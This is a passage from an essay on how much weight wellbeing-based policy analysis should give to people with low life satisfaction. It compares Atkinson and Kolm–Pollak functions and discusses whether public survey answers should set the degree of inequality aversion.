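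Someone who takes zero well-being to mean a life no better than death could place it at 2 out of 10. Cooper and colleagues mention an earlier study whose participants judged being dead to be about as good as a life at that level. But the formula would then give unlimited weight to a tiny gain for someone at 2, and it would be undefined for people at 0 or 1. Cooper and colleagues' own participants were very unwilling to risk death even when their life was at 2, which suggests a lower zero.

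The problem also affects comparisons with research on incomes. An α for life satisfaction depends on where a researcher puts the zero, but an α for incomes doesn't, because zero income has a clear meaning. So the fact that both are sometimes close to 0.5 isn't very informative.

A Kolm–Pollak function avoids the problem. With k = 0.1, it also fits the median answers better overall than the Atkinson function, especially in the middle of the scale. The two functions differ most at the bottom. Moving someone from 0 to 1 counts about three times as much as moving someone from 2 to 3 under the Atkinson function with α = 0.48, but only 1.2 times as much under the Kolm–Pollak function with k = 0.1. The survey didn't ask about steps below 2, so it doesn't directly support either figure. For a policy aimed at the most miserable people, the choice of function could matter more than the survey answers.

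### Whether public opinion should decide

Layard and Oparina regard the right degree of inequality aversion as an ethical question with no scientific answer, but they think political decisions should take account of what the public believes. They focus on the median because they think the median voter's opinion should be decisive. If officials keep equal weights, they are also making an ethical choice, and neither survey supports it.

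Asking the public also limits the influence of experts' own values. The economist Manski worries that economists often assume welfare functions that have little to do with people's actual, varied preferences, and says they sometimes choose a function because it justifies a policy they already favour. An analyst who has to use weights from a published survey has less room to choose a function for that reason.

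On the other hand, a popular ethical view can be wrong. Few respondents will have considered the arguments about risk, the separateness of persons or the meaning of a unit of well-being, and a ten-minute survey gives them little time to do so. Using the public's weights also raises a problem of fairness, because the weights matter most to the small number of people with very low life satisfaction, while the median respondent is much better off and the most satisfied people give the worse off the least extra weight. The extra weight given to the badly off could therefore fall as more people became very satisfied, which seems odd if the badly off have a strong claim to help.

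Anyone who wants to follow public opinion still has to choose how to summarise it. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, while the mean depends on how researchers make different people's preferences comparable. They also have to decide whether caution about small risks is a mistake to correct. Cooper and colleagues point out that overriding people's stated preferences in this way is in tension with democracy, but leaving a known bias in the weights could lead to policies that the same people would reject on reflection.

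If the public should decide how to weight life satisfaction, it should arguably also decide whether to measure it at all. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, report that survey respondents put the highest value on improvements in their family's well-being, financial security and health. The researchers suggest that theories of well-being may overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction. A government could consistently defer to the public on only one of these questions if it had a reason to treat them differently.

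The UK government warns that survey responses about hypothetical choices are often biased or inconsistent, and prefers evidence from real behaviour. It still uses surveys to value health, because there is often nothing better. Real behaviour slightly supports Layard and Oparina's results, since people who give money to charity had an α of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for those who don't.

These objections are stronger against making the survey weights binding than against showing them to decision-makers. The UK government already requires analysts who weight income effects to present the unweighted figures too. Analysts could do the same with WELLBYs and report the degree of inequality aversion at which the ranking changes. For policies A and B, ministers would then see that B produces more points in total, but that A is better for anyone whose α is above 0.29, if zero well-being is set at the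 bottom of the scale.
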